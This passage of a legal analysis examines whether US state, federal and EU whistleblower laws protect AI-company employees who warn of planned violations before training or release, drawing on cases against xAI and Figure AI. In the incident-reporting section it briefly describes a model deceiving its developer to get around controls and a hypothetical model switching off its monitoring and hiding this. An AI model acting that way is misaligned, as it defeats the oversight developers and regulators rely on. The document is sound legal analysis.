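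In the example, on February 1 managers approve a training run 20 times the size of the European threshold. If nobody has sent the notice by February 20, an employee who reports this is reporting a missed deadline, because the duty to give notice already applies even though training will not begin for almost six weeks.

The company might reply that it did not yet "know". It probably does know once it has approved a budget for a run of a stated size, but probably not while the run is only an engineer's proposal that managers may still reject. The Commission's 2025 guidelines ask developers to estimate the computing power before the main training run starts, so the company would struggle to claim ignorance after that.

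A more serious objection is that the AI Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and defines the "provider", who must give the notice, as someone who places a model on the market. The company could argue that it has no obligations until October. For the notice, that argument is weak because the words "will be met" would then have almost no effect. It is stronger if the company intends to use the model only internally and never sell it in Europe.

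The same exclusion makes it less clear when the act's main safety duties begin. Article 55 requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, assess and mitigate the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. It expressly covers risks from a model's "development", and the Commission's guidelines treat a model's lifecycle as starting with the main training run. On that reading, a company that ignores the risks during training is already breaking the law, though the company could argue that the exclusion gives it until release to comply. The EU's courts do not appear to have decided the question.

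These duties began on August 2, 2025, but the Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models only a year later. A company that failed to give a required notice during that year still broke the law. Developers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to bring them into compliance. In November 2025, the Commission proposed a package of amendments, the "digital omnibus", that would delay the rules for high-risk uses such as screening job applicants but would not change these dates.

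### Filing before training in New York and Illinois

Under New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, from January 1, 2027, a large frontier developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) imposes the same rule in that state, but California has no equivalent.

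Because of the word "develop," this duty applies before release. But the statement covers only the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts, not the model's safety. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day plus any unpaid fees. If the company starts training on April 1 and files on May 1, it could owe each state $30,000, a trivial sum for a company of this size. An employee who reports the missing statement would be reporting a real violation, but probably not her main concern.

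The company could argue that it breaks no law until late May. All three states define a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations, and this run passes that figure only after 50 days. New York's and California's definitions of a frontier developer are a fairly good answer to this, because they include a company that has begun training and "intends to use" that much computing power. Illinois left out the words about intention, so the argument is somewhat stronger there.

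The argument would not help a company that already runs a frontier model in the state, because such a company needs a statement on file from January 1 whether or not it trains another model.

### The company's own safety framework

California requires a large frontier developer to publish a "frontier AI framework" that describes how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must have helped with weapons of mass destruction, committed a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaped human control. New York's act imposes the same duty.

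The developer must also "comply with" its framework, so its own promises largely determine when it breaks the law. Suppose the company promises in its framework to test every model for its ability to help make biological weapons before staff may use it. If staff start using the new model on July 15 without the test, the violation occurs that day, 11 weeks before release. If the company promised only to run the test before release, it has not yet broken that promise in July, and an employee who reports then that managers plan to skip the test is reporting a planned violation.

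A company therefore has a reason to promise little or to delay its promises. Neither law sets a minimum standard of safety, but both constrain the company somewhat by requiring its framework to cover certain subjects, including how it reviews risks when it decides to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally". California requires the company to describe only how it "approaches" each subject, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them.

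The company may also change its framework, and it has 30 days to publish a material change and explain the reasons. If on July 10 it drops its promise to test before internal use, it can wait until August 9 to tell the public. An employee who reports the missing test on July 20 might then learn that the company had already dropped the promise. The statutes do not settle whether the company must follow the published version until it publishes another. She could argue that it must, but the 30-day period suggests that a change can take effect before it is published.

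Illinois will not require a framework or an independent auditor until January 1, 2028, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains. But the clause that penalises a company for failing to follow "its own frontier AI framework" has no separate start date, and companies covered by California's law will already have a framework in 2027. The Illinois attorney general could try to enforce the clause a year early, though a court would probably hold that it cannot be enforced until Illinois requires a framework.

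### Internal use and outside testing

A developer must publish the transparency report before or when it deploys the model. The report must describe the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them, and a large developer must add summaries of its risk assessments. The state laws define deployment as making a model available to a third party, with an exception for people who receive it mainly to develop or evaluate it. The company can therefore let its own staff use the model from July, and outside experts test it in September, without publishing a report. The missing report would not become a violation until October 1.

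Two other duties apply during those months. First, a large developer must send the state a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. A developer that never assesses this risk has nothing to summarise, although it may be breaking its framework.

Second, developers must report critical safety incidents. Most of the definition concerns actual harm, such as deaths after a company loses control of a model. But it also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the company's controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Such deception could occur on the company's servers before anyone outside has used the model.

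California gives a company 15 days from discovery to report an incident, whereas New York and Illinois give it 72 hours from when it knows enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred. Suppose engineers find conclusive evidence on August 2 that the model switched off its monitoring and hid the fact. If the company has not reported it by August 10, it has already broken the law in New York and Illinois. It still has a week left in California, so an employee there who says that managers have decided to keep quiet is predicting a violation.

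The civil penalties for these failures, up to $1 million for a first violation, apply only to large frontier developers. A smaller frontier developer must still publish a basic transparency report, report incidents and avoid misleading statements. Failing to do so violates the statute, but the attorney general cannot seek that penalty. An employee's report can therefore concern a violation for which the employer would not be fined.

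### When is a broken promise illegal?

No statute backs many of the safety promises AI companies make. On September 29, 2026, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump. In December the White House said that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31 (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, December 2026).

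If one of these companies has no auditor on January 2, it has broken its promise, but that alone is not a violation of law. The president's signature does not make the promise a statute or a regulation, so a law that protects reports of "a violation of law" would not normally cover an employee who reports the broken promise. Illinois will require large developers to hire an auditor, but not until 2028.

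A promise can become binding if a law adopts it. California's legislature noted in SB 53 that the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily. In 2025, an employee who reported that her company had skipped a test promised in its framework was usually reporting a breach of company policy. Since January 2026, the same omission by a large developer can violate state law. A company could also make the accord's promises enforceable in California by writing them into its framework. If it wrote them into a federal contract and billed the government while hiding that it had broken them, it might violate the False Claims Act.

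A false public statement about a voluntary commitment can also be illegal. All three state laws prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how the company manages it, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. If a company announces that an independent auditor is reviewing its safety controls but has not hired one, it has probably violated California's ban. The same announcement could be securities fraud if it misled investors about something important to them, or a deceptive practice under federal consumer law.

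Statements about the future are harder to judge. A company that promised to hire an auditor, intended to do so, and then ran out of time did not lie. But if managers made that promise in October after deciding to hire nobody, they misrepresented their intentions when they made it. An employee who reports this in November may be reporting an existing violation, even though the deadline for hiring the auditor has not arrived. She would need evidence of what managers intended in October, such as an email, because a missed deadline alone would not show that they never meant to keep the promise.

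### Laws that have not taken effect

The New York and Illinois acts raise another timing problem in December 2026, because the governors have signed them but nobody can violate them yet. Under the RAISE Act, a company can lawfully train a frontier model in New York without a disclosure statement until January 1, 2027.

In a California case, Auto-Chlor System of Washington fired Scott Rope on December 30, 2010, two days before a new state law on paid leave for organ donors took effect. When the company hired him that September, Rope said that he planned to donate a kidney to his disabled sister in February. He later asked for paid leave under the new law. He received satisfactory reviews from September to December, according to JD Supra, a site that publishes law firms' articles.

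In *Rope v. Auto-Chlor System of Washington* (2013), the California Court of Appeal rejected Rope's claims under the donor law because the law did not apply retroactively. The court allowed him to sue for discrimination, reasoning that the company may have fired him "preemptively" to avoid an expense connected with his sister's disability. It also allowed a related claim that the dismissal violated public policy. Both of the claims it allowed relied on law already in force when he was fired.

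Rope also sued under section 1102.5, California's general whistleblower statute, and lost because he had neither reported suspected unlawful activity to a government agency nor refused to break the law. The court therefore did not decide whether the section protects an employee who reports a future violation of a law that has not taken effect. The first ground is now out of date. Liu writes in a later case, *People ex rel. Garcia-Brower v. Kolla's, Inc*, that the Court of Appeal there recognised that the current version of the section covers disclosures to an employer.

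In July 2015, California's governor signed legislation designed to overturn the *Rope* decision, according to the California Employment Law Report's *Rope v. Auto-Chlor Sys. of Washington*. The legislation dealt with the part of the ruling on whether asking for an accommodation is protected activity, and did not make new laws apply before their start dates.

An Illinois employee could be in Rope's position this month. Suppose she works on model safety and warns her manager that the company will keep training in January without filing its disclosure statement. If the company fires her on December 30, before SB 315's ban on retaliation takes effect, *Rope*'s reasoning suggests that the ban would not cover her. A California decision does not bind Illinois judges, but American courts generally presume that new statutes do not apply to past conduct. She would have to rely on an older law. If the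 company fires her on January 4 instead, the ban will be in force, so at least that objection would not apply.

An employee in California might be protected if she reports a violation of a law that she wrongly believes is already in effect. In a 2025 case, the state's Court of Appeal wrote that someone suing under section 1102.5 may not rely on a violation of "a nonexistent law", but that misinterpreting a real one does not necessarily defeat the claim (JD Supra's *Wage Complaints in California*). A statute that the governor has signed is real even before it takes effect, so an employee who reasonably believes that it already applies can argue that she has merely misinterpreted it. She can't argue this if she knows the start date, because she is then predicting a violation.

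But her prediction may be unusually reliable, because the violation requires no further decision. If a training run began on December 1 and will continue until February, it will become unlawful on January 1 if the company carries on without filing.

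## Would a warning before training or deployment be protected?

California's SB 53 protects some employees who report that a frontier developer "has violated" it. On its face, that wording does not cover a violation planned for next month. The law also protects warnings about catastrophic danger, even if the developer has broken no rule. Whether an early warning is protected therefore depends on whether it concerns a future violation or a catastrophic danger. It also depends on the employee's job, her location and whom she tells.

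### California's "has violated"

The chapter of the California Labor Code that begins at section 1107 prohibits a frontier developer from retaliating against a "covered employee" for giving information to the state attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. She must have reasonable cause to believe that the information discloses either a violation of SB 53 or a "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" from a catastrophic risk.

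California's violation clause is harder to apply to future violations than Michigan's, because it requires that the company "has violated" the law, while Michigan's phrase "a violation" can refer to a future event. Arizona's lawmakers wrote "has violated, is violating or will violate", but California's used only "has violated". An ongoing violation should still qualify, because a company that began breaking the law last week has already violated it.

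An employee's best reply is that SB 53 requires courts to construe it liberally, and that the legislature's findings mention keeping officials informed of "ongoing and emerging risks". But judges normally use such a requirement to choose between plausible readings of unclear words, and the wording of the violation clause is fairly clear. No court appears to have ruled on the point, but a California judge would probably hold that the clause doesn't cover a mere plan to break SB 53.

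The chapter also covers few people. It protects only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". An engineer who tests models for help with biological weapons should qualify, while a colleague who writes training software probably would not. The communications manager who publishes the company's transparency reports might not qualify either, although she may be the first to learn that managers have decided not to publish one. The definition excludes contractors because it refers only to employees.

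A covered employee can also lose protection by telling the wrong person. The list of people to whom a covered employee can safely report under section 1107.1 does not include journalists or the state's Office of Emergency Services, even though developers must report critical safety incidents to that office and members of the public may do so too.

Large developers must set up a channel for anonymous reports, give the reporting employee monthly updates on any investigation, and share the reports every quarter with directors and officers, except anyone she accuses. She can use the channel if she believes in good faith that there is a danger or a violation, but to win a retaliation claim she needs reasonable cause for that belief. An employee with an honest belief but no reasonable cause for it could therefore be entitled to use the channel and still have no remedy if the company identified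 her and fired her.

The remedies suit an employee who warns of a problem before a release, because she can ask a judge for a temporary order against retaliation while her case continues. The judge must consider whether the way she was treated would discourage other covered employees from speaking. The order stays in force during an appeal. An engineer fired in July might get her job back before an October release, instead of winning damages years later.

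### The general laws in California, New York and Illinois

California employees outside the safety team can still use section 1102.5(b), the state's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 expressly preserves. It protects any employee with reasonable cause to believe that her information "discloses a violation" of a state or federal statute. She can disclose it to a government agency, a supervisor or a colleague with authority to investigate. The Office of Emergency Services should count as a government agency, which fills one of the gaps in SB 53.

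The phrase "discloses a violation" leaves open when the violation must occur, and California's appellate courts do not appear to have settled whether it covers a future one. An employee could point to *Reid*, which protected a federal civil servant who reported an imminent violation under similar wording. California's Court of Appeal has drawn on federal civil service cases before, in *Mize-Kurzman v. Marin Community College District* (2012), to decide when a disagreement over policy counts as whistleblowing under section 1102.5. An employer would cite *Pace* and argue that information about a plan does not disclose a violation.

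An early draft of New York's RAISE Act would have protected employees who reported activities posing a "substantial risk" of critical harm, according to Whistleblower Network News' *New York’s Proposed RAISE Act Includes Employee Protections for AI Whistleblowers* (2025). The final act appears to have no such clause. A New York employee would have to use section 740 of the state's Labor Law, which lawmakers broadened in 2021. The new wording covers an "activity, policy or practice" that the employee reasonably believes "is in violation of law", as Pospis Law's *Proposed Amendments to New York’s Whistleblower Law Pass Senate and Assembly* (2021) shows.

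The verb is in the present tense, as in *Livingston*, but the word "policy" helps an employee who reports early, because a company can have an unlawful policy before anyone applies it. If managers decide in July to release models without the reports the law requires, an employee can argue that this policy is already in violation of the law. The company could answer that one decision about one model isn't a policy. Section 740 also generally requires an employee to raise the problem with her employer before going to a public body, so that the employer has a chance to correct it. It would be odd if the law gave the employer that chance only after the damage was done.

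Illinois will protect AI employees in two ways from January 1, 2027. Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538*, the enacted version of SB 315, defines a covered employee almost exactly as California does, and Davis Wright Tremaine says the act closely mirrors SB 53. A covered employee who reports a plan would therefore probably face the same difficulty as in California. According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, the act also amends the state's general Whistleblower Act to prohibit retaliation for good-faith disclosures of violations.

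That general act already covers ordinary employees who believe in good faith that an activity, policy or practice of the employer "violates" the law or "poses a substantial and specific danger" to employees, public health or safety. An engineer in Illinois can make the same argument about an unlawful policy as an engineer in New York, and may find good faith easier to prove than a reasonable belief.

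### The bill in Congress

In May 2025 Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (S. 1792) in the U.S. Senate. It would cover current and former employees and independent contractors at any employer, and they could report to a regulator, the Justice Department, Congress or a manager. An employee who won her case would get her job back and twice her lost pay. The employer could not make her give up these rights by contract or force the dispute into private arbitration.

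The bill defines two things that an employee could report. An "AI security vulnerability" is a failure or lapse in security that "could potentially allow" someone to steal or otherwise acquire leading AI technology. The lapse must already exist, but the theft need not have happened. An engineer who finds a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) on an unlocked server would be reporting an existing lapse, even if nobody ever steals them.

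An "AI violation" is either a violation of federal law connected with AI or a failure "to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" that AI "may pose" to public safety, public health or national security. A breach of SB 53 would not meet the first half of this definition because SB 53 is a state law. The second half can cover a danger that has not yet caused harm, but the company must already have failed to respond to it appropriately.

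Suppose an engineer tells her manager that a model could help someone make a nerve agent. The company could argue that no "AI violation" had occurred when she spoke, because the manager had not yet had time to mishandle her warning. If he dismisses her concern and she then repeats it, the company can no longer make that argument. A court might protect the first warning anyway, since the company had already built a dangerous model without safeguards, but the drafters could have avoided the question.

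They also copied the troublesome verb "constitutes," on which Judge Niemeyer relied in *Livingston*. The bill protects reports of conduct that the employee reasonably believes "constitutes" a vulnerability or violation. Sophie Luskin, a technology policy researcher at Princeton, wrote that employees would only have to act in good faith and would not have to prove that anyone had broken the law (Luskin, in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*). She is right about proof, but good faith would not be enough for an employee who relied on her belief about the conduct, because the text requires that belief to be reasonable. Neither point settles whether the belief can be about a violation that has not yet happened.

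The bill has not become law. BillTrack50 lists seven sponsors and shows no action since the bill was referred to a Senate committee on May 15, 2025. Members of the House introduced a companion bill the same day, according to AIP's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act of 2025*. If neither bill passes before the present Congress ends on January 3, 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce the legislation.

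### Investors and public companies

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act generally covers companies with publicly traded shares and the subsidiaries included in their accounts. Among AI developers, that includes Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft. Elon Musk's xAI became part of the rocket company SpaceX in February 2026, and SpaceX had scheduled a share offering for June 12, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026). The act normally doesn't apply to a company that is preparing to list, even one that has filed a draft prospectus, until its shares are registered or it has to file regular public reports. Whether the act covers an employee there may therefore depend on whether either had happened by the time her employer punished her.

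A missing safety report is not on the act's list of frauds, so an engineer would have to connect it with a listed fraud, for example by showing that managers were about to tell shareholders that the model complied with every AI law. The timing rule would then depend on where she sued, and she would have a better chance in New Jersey, where *Wiest* applies, than in Virginia, where *Livingston* does.

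The act can also help employees who signed arbitration agreements keep their whistleblower claims in court. In a case against Tesla, a court kept an employee's Sarbanes-Oxley claim but sent his other claims to arbitration, according to Seward & Kissel's *Employment Litigation Roundup* (2024). The arbitrator then decided that he had not reasonably believed his complaint to the SEC concerned a securities violation, and Tesla tried to use that finding to defeat the claim still in court.

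Dodd-Frank can apply to private developers too, because the law against securities fraud applies when a private company sells shares to investors. The SEC's rule covers warnings of future violations, but the engineer must write to the SEC before the company punishes her, and her report must concern securities law. An email to her manager about a missing safety report meets neither requirement.

### Article 87 in the European Union

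Since August 2, 2026, Article 87 of the EU's AI Act has applied the 2019 whistleblower directive to reports of breaches of the Act. Employees can therefore be protected for reporting a breach that is "very likely" to occur, even if they don't work in safety. In Ireland the threshold is only "likely", so employees there may be able to report earlier than employees in Germany.

The directive's definition of breaches covers both unlawful acts and acts that "defeat the object or the purpose" of EU rules. This could help an employee who discovers that her company has split a training run between two subsidiaries so that neither appears to reach the legal threshold. The directive can also protect an employee who goes to the press if she reasonably believes that a breach may present an "imminent or manifest danger to the public interest". California's chapter has no equivalent. An engineer working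 in San Francisco probably could not use the directive against her American employer merely because it sells the model in Europe, since EU countries enforce the directive through their own employment laws.

### A model released without its report

Suppose the company from the earlier example starts training its first frontier model on April 1, 2027, and plans to release it on October 1. The three state laws require a transparency report on or before the release date. An engineer who tests the model for catastrophic risks learns that managers do not intend to publish one. She might warn her manager by email on any of three dates.

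On March 1, before training, she has only a planning document that leaves out the report. SB 53's whistleblower chapter does not apply, because a company becomes a frontier developer only when it begins training a frontier model, and this company has not yet begun training its first. If it had already trained one, the chapter would apply, but its violation clause would still be worded "has violated". Under section 1102.5, she would be predicting a breach seven months ahead by a company that SB 53 does not yet regulate.

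By July 1 managers have decided to release the model in three months without a report. This decision is much better evidence, and it is close to the instruction that Robena Reid reported. The reason for omitting the report also matters. If the company's framework requires an assessment of biological risk before any decision to release, and managers skipped it, the company has already broken its framework and so has violated SB 53. The engineer can report that violation now, even though the release without a report is still in the future.

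On September 30 the violation is a day away, but the violation clause in SB 53, read literally, still does not cover it. The clause would protect the engineer only if she waited until the release, when her warning would be least useful. Section 1102.5 would protect her if California's courts followed *Reid*, because the violation is imminent.

Even on the day before release, the absence of a published report proves very little by itself, because the law lets the company publish it at the moment of release. The engineer needs evidence that the company has decided not to publish, such as a manager's email saying so, and she should quote it in her warning.

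The EU does not require an identical report, so the example for an engineer in Dublin is a company that plans not to publish the summary of training data that Article 53 of the AI Act requires when a model goes on the market. In the table, each engineer works in the place whose law she uses and reports only the planned omission. "Settled" means that the statute's text or a binding decision gives a clear answer, and "inference" means that a court could reasonably disagree.

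| Law | March 1: before training | July 1: after the release decision | September 30: the day before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, violation clause | No (settled) | Probably not (inference) | Probably not (inference) |
| California's section 1102.5(b) | Probably not (inference) | Uncertain (inference) | Probably yes (inference) |
| New York's section 740 | Probably not (inference) | Uncertain (inference) | Uncertain (inference) |
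| SB 315's rules for covered employees | No (inference) | Probably not (inference) | Probably not (inference) |
| Illinois Whistleblower Act | Probably not (inference) | Uncertain (inference) | Uncertain (inference) |
| S. 1792, if Congress passed it | No, state law only (settled) | No (settled) | No (settled) |
| Sarbanes-Oxley | No, without a listed fraud (settled) | No (settled) | No (settled) |
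| Dodd-Frank | No, without a report to the SEC (settled) | No (settled) | No (settled) |
| AI Act, Article 87, in Ireland | Uncertain (inference) | Probably yes (inference) | Yes, with evidence of the decision (inference) |

The engineer's protection in New York and Illinois is still uncertain on the last day because her best argument there rests on an existing policy, which is no more unlawful on September 30 than it was in July. California's section 1102.5 does not mention policies, so she would argue that the violation is imminent, and that argument gets stronger as the date approaches.

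If the company fires the California engineer within 90 days of a protected complaint, another section of the Labor Code, 98.6, creates a presumption of retaliation. For a complaint made on July 1, that period ends on September 29. But the presumption does not help her establish that the complaint was protected in the first place.

### A dangerous model that breaks no rule

Now suppose the company has followed every rule. It has filed its statement, kept to its framework and drafted its transparency report. On July 20 the engineer finds that the new model, which staff have been using for five days, can guide a novice through making a dangerous virus. The framework's threshold for concern is higher than she thinks is safe, and managers still intend to release the model in October.

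SB 53's danger clause might help the engineer, even though the violation clause does not. It applies if the developer's activities "pose" a danger that results from a catastrophic risk. "Pose" is in the present tense, but a catastrophic risk is a risk that the developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model *will* contribute to mass harm. The harm can therefore be in the future as long as the risk exists now. In July the company is already storing and using the model, which thieves could steal or an employee could misuse, so she doesn't have to base her case on the October release.

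The company could argue that its present activities are safe because the weights are secure and engineers will add safeguards before release. She would respond with evidence to the contrary, such as a decision to release the model unchanged or a test in which the safeguards failed. A judge would probably also consider how likely and serious the harm was, as the Federal Circuit did in *Chambers*.

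The definition of catastrophic risk is hard to meet. Its 50-person threshold excludes the risk that a model might help someone poison 30 people. The definition also excludes risks from instructions that anyone could find online in substantially the same form, which gives the company an obvious defence in a case about biology.

The whistleblower chapter of SB 53 covers more models than the rest of the act. Its definition of catastrophic risk refers to "foundation" models, meaning general-purpose models of any size, whereas the duties elsewhere in the act concern "frontier" models above the computing threshold. A covered employee of a frontier developer can therefore report danger from one of the company's smaller models too. That matters if a small model trained on laboratory data is better at biology than the company's flagship model.

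The danger clause is much weaker before any training. A company planning its first frontier model is not yet a frontier developer. A company that already has one is covered, but an employee who warns that its *next* model will be dangerous is describing something that does not exist yet. She could try to show that the plan itself creates the risk, for instance because the company is collecting data on pathogens to train the model.

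New York's section 740 and the Illinois Whistleblower Act would give broader protection to an employee who reports the July finding, because their danger clauses cover employees outside the safety team and have no 50-person threshold. A California software engineer who is not responsible for safety has less protection, because section 1102.5(b) requires a violation. If she overhears the test results and objects to the release, neither California law clearly protects her, however grave the danger.

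In Europe it is harder to assume that no rule has been broken, because an engineer in Dublin could describe an unmitigated danger as a breach of the duty to mitigate systemic risks under Article 55 of the AI Act, or as a breach likely to occur at release.

### The engineer who sued xAI

A California case filed on June 9, 2026, concerns warnings like these. Devin Kim joined xAI in April 2024, when it had about 30 employees, and built tools for collecting training data. In *Complaint Kim v. xAI and SpaceX* (2026), his lawyers at Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight allege that he began complaining about inadequate safety work in December 2024. They say he warned in January 2025 that the chatbot Grok could give usable guidance on making bombs or biological weapons, and proposed stronger tests for biological risk in July. They also say he studied racial bias in the model and sent a report to the legal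 department in August.

Kim says that co-founder Jimmy Ba fired him on September 15, 2025, telling him that the safety project was "not working out." Kim had been due to present his work to the company's leaders that week. Claims Journal reported that xAI and SpaceX did not immediately respond to a request for comment on the suit. No court appears to have ruled on his claims.

Kim's main claim is under section 1102.5(b), and his lawyers' wording shows the timing problem. They say he complained that xAI's neglect of safety "virtually guaranteed" that it would commit unlawful acts, which is a prediction. In the legal claim itself, they first say he had reasonable cause to believe his information disclosed violations, then say it implicated "potential violations".

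Kim's complaints differ in how much they depend on future events. He believed that xAI was misleading consumers by presenting Grok as safe and unbiased. If the company had already made such statements, he was reporting an existing violation, and this is probably his strongest argument. His complaint about weapons is harder to defend. His lawyers cite a federal statute that forbids distributing instructions for explosives or weapons of mass destruction to someone the distributor knows intends to commit a violent crime. A developer rarely knows that about a particular user in advance. Kim needs only reasonable cause to believe there was a violation, but xAI can argue that he was describing what Grok might do for some future user.

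They also rely on a section of the California Government Code under which nobody "should" face discrimination in the design or use of AI systems. That reads more like a statement of principle than a prohibition, so xAI may argue that no company can violate it.

SB 53 could not help Kim because the governor signed it two weeks after he lost his job. If it had been in force, it might have protected only some of his warnings. He led a group building research tools until he moved full-time to the safety team in July 2025, so he was probably not a covered employee when he warned about bioweapons in January. His complaints about bias would never have met the definition of a catastrophic risk.

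The complaint also describes an attempted violation before a release. Kim alleges that in about August 2025 Ba misrepresented aspects of a coding model to avoid testing that EU law required, and that Musk had to intervene. An employee who reported such false statements would have been reporting conduct that had already occurred, even though the model had not yet been released. Kim does not allege that he reported them.

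### Warnings about a humanoid robot

Robert Gruendel, the former head of product safety at the robotics company Figure AI, sued in the federal court for Northern California on November 21, 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025). He alleges that in tests that July a humanoid robot moved at superhuman speed and struck with more than twice the force needed to fracture an adult's skull. He messaged the chief executive that the robots could cause severe permanent injury. He also says a malfunctioning robot punched a refrigerator beside an employee and left a quarter-inch-deep gash in the steel door.

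Figure fired him in September, by his account within weeks of giving him a $10,000 raise. A spokesperson said the company had dismissed him for poor performance and called his claims "falsehoods", according to Gizmodo's *You Must Read This Riveting Whistleblower Lawsuit About Allegedly Dangerous Robots*. There appears to be no ruling on the merits or announced settlement.

Some of Gruendel's warnings concerned people already working next to the robots. California employers must keep workplaces safe, so a missing safety procedure or emergency stop button could be an existing violation even though nobody had been hurt. The French firm DDG summarises his legal grounds as section 1102.5, the 90-day presumption in section 98.6 and public policy. All three fit these warnings fairly well.

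He had also written a plan for making the robots safe enough for people's homes, which the chief executive allegedly ignored. Figure had not yet started selling the robots for home use, so a warning that they would be unsafe there would be a prediction, and section 1102.5 has no danger clause that would cover it. SB 53 would help only if Figure trained models above the law's computing threshold. Even then, a robot that might injure one family would not count as a catastrophic risk.

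Gruendel also says that managers weakened a safety plan after investors had seen it, and that he told the managers this "could be interpreted as fraudulent". Dodd-Frank would have protected that complaint only if he had also sent it to the SEC before his dismissal.

### How could legislators close the gap?

The simplest fix to SB 53 would be to replace "has violated" with "has violated, is violating or is likely to violate". The New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the labor law and the civil service law* (2025) would apply a similar idea to employers of every kind. It would protect employees who act on an honest and reasonable belief that misconduct by a business "has or will occur", according to BillTrack50's summary. The bill was in committee in January 2026. "Likely" would suit AI better than "will", because release plans change often and few employees can be confident that something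 will happen.

Developers could object that "likely" invites premature reports. Before every release, some tests are unfinished and some documents unwritten, and an anxious employee could report each one as a coming violation. This is a reasonable objection where the law sets a deadline that the company can still meet. A narrower amendment would address it by covering only a violation that the developer "has decided to commit or has instructed an employee to commit". That would protect the engineer with the July email but not a colleague who had only noticed an empty folder. However, it would not cover accidental violations, such as an incident report that will be late because nobody has been assigned to write it.

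Another approach is to leave the whistleblower clause alone and make the developer's duty take effect earlier. If SB 53 required developers to file the transparency report with the state within 14 days of deciding to release a model, the company in the example would be in breach by July 16, and the engineer could report an existing violation with 11 weeks to spare. The deadline has to run from something that has already happened. A deadline of "30 days before release" would work less well, because the company could always say it had not set a release date. Companies would dislike giving officials early notice of their products, and some would delay the formal decision to avoid it.

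Protecting more employees may matter more than rewording the law to cover future violations. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, praised SB 53 for protecting internal reports and requiring notices of employees' rights, but thought the protections fell short overall. S. 1792 would cover anyone who works for the company, including contractors. Brad Carson, the president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argued in a statement published by Senator Coons's office (2025) that employees have firsthand knowledge of practices that may endanger the public. That applies equally to engineers who maintain the servers and those who write the risk assessments.

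The usual argument for protecting only a narrow class of people is that a wider class would protect more people who take unreleased research to the government, and some of that research would be dangerous in the wrong hands. SB 53 already reduces this risk by exempting covered employees' reports from public records requests and requiring officials to "strongly consider" trade secrets and national security before passing them on. A law that protected more people could keep the same limits on who may receive a report.

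Any of these changes would meet opposition. The California State Assembly's committee analysis of SB 53 lists the AI developer Anthropic among the bill's supporters, and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress as opponents. It lists the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet as opposed unless the bill was amended. Those positions concerned the whole bill, so they are weak evidence of what each group would think of a longer list of verbs.

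In S. 1792, the drafters could add "or is likely to result in" after "constitutes" and extend "AI violation" to state laws. Without the second change, the bill would not cover breaches of SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 as such, although these impose the most specific duties on frontier developers of any American statutes. Some members of Congress might refuse to use federal remedies to support state AI laws they would prefer to override. Adding "or is likely to result in" is less contentious and would prevent another decision like *Livingston*.
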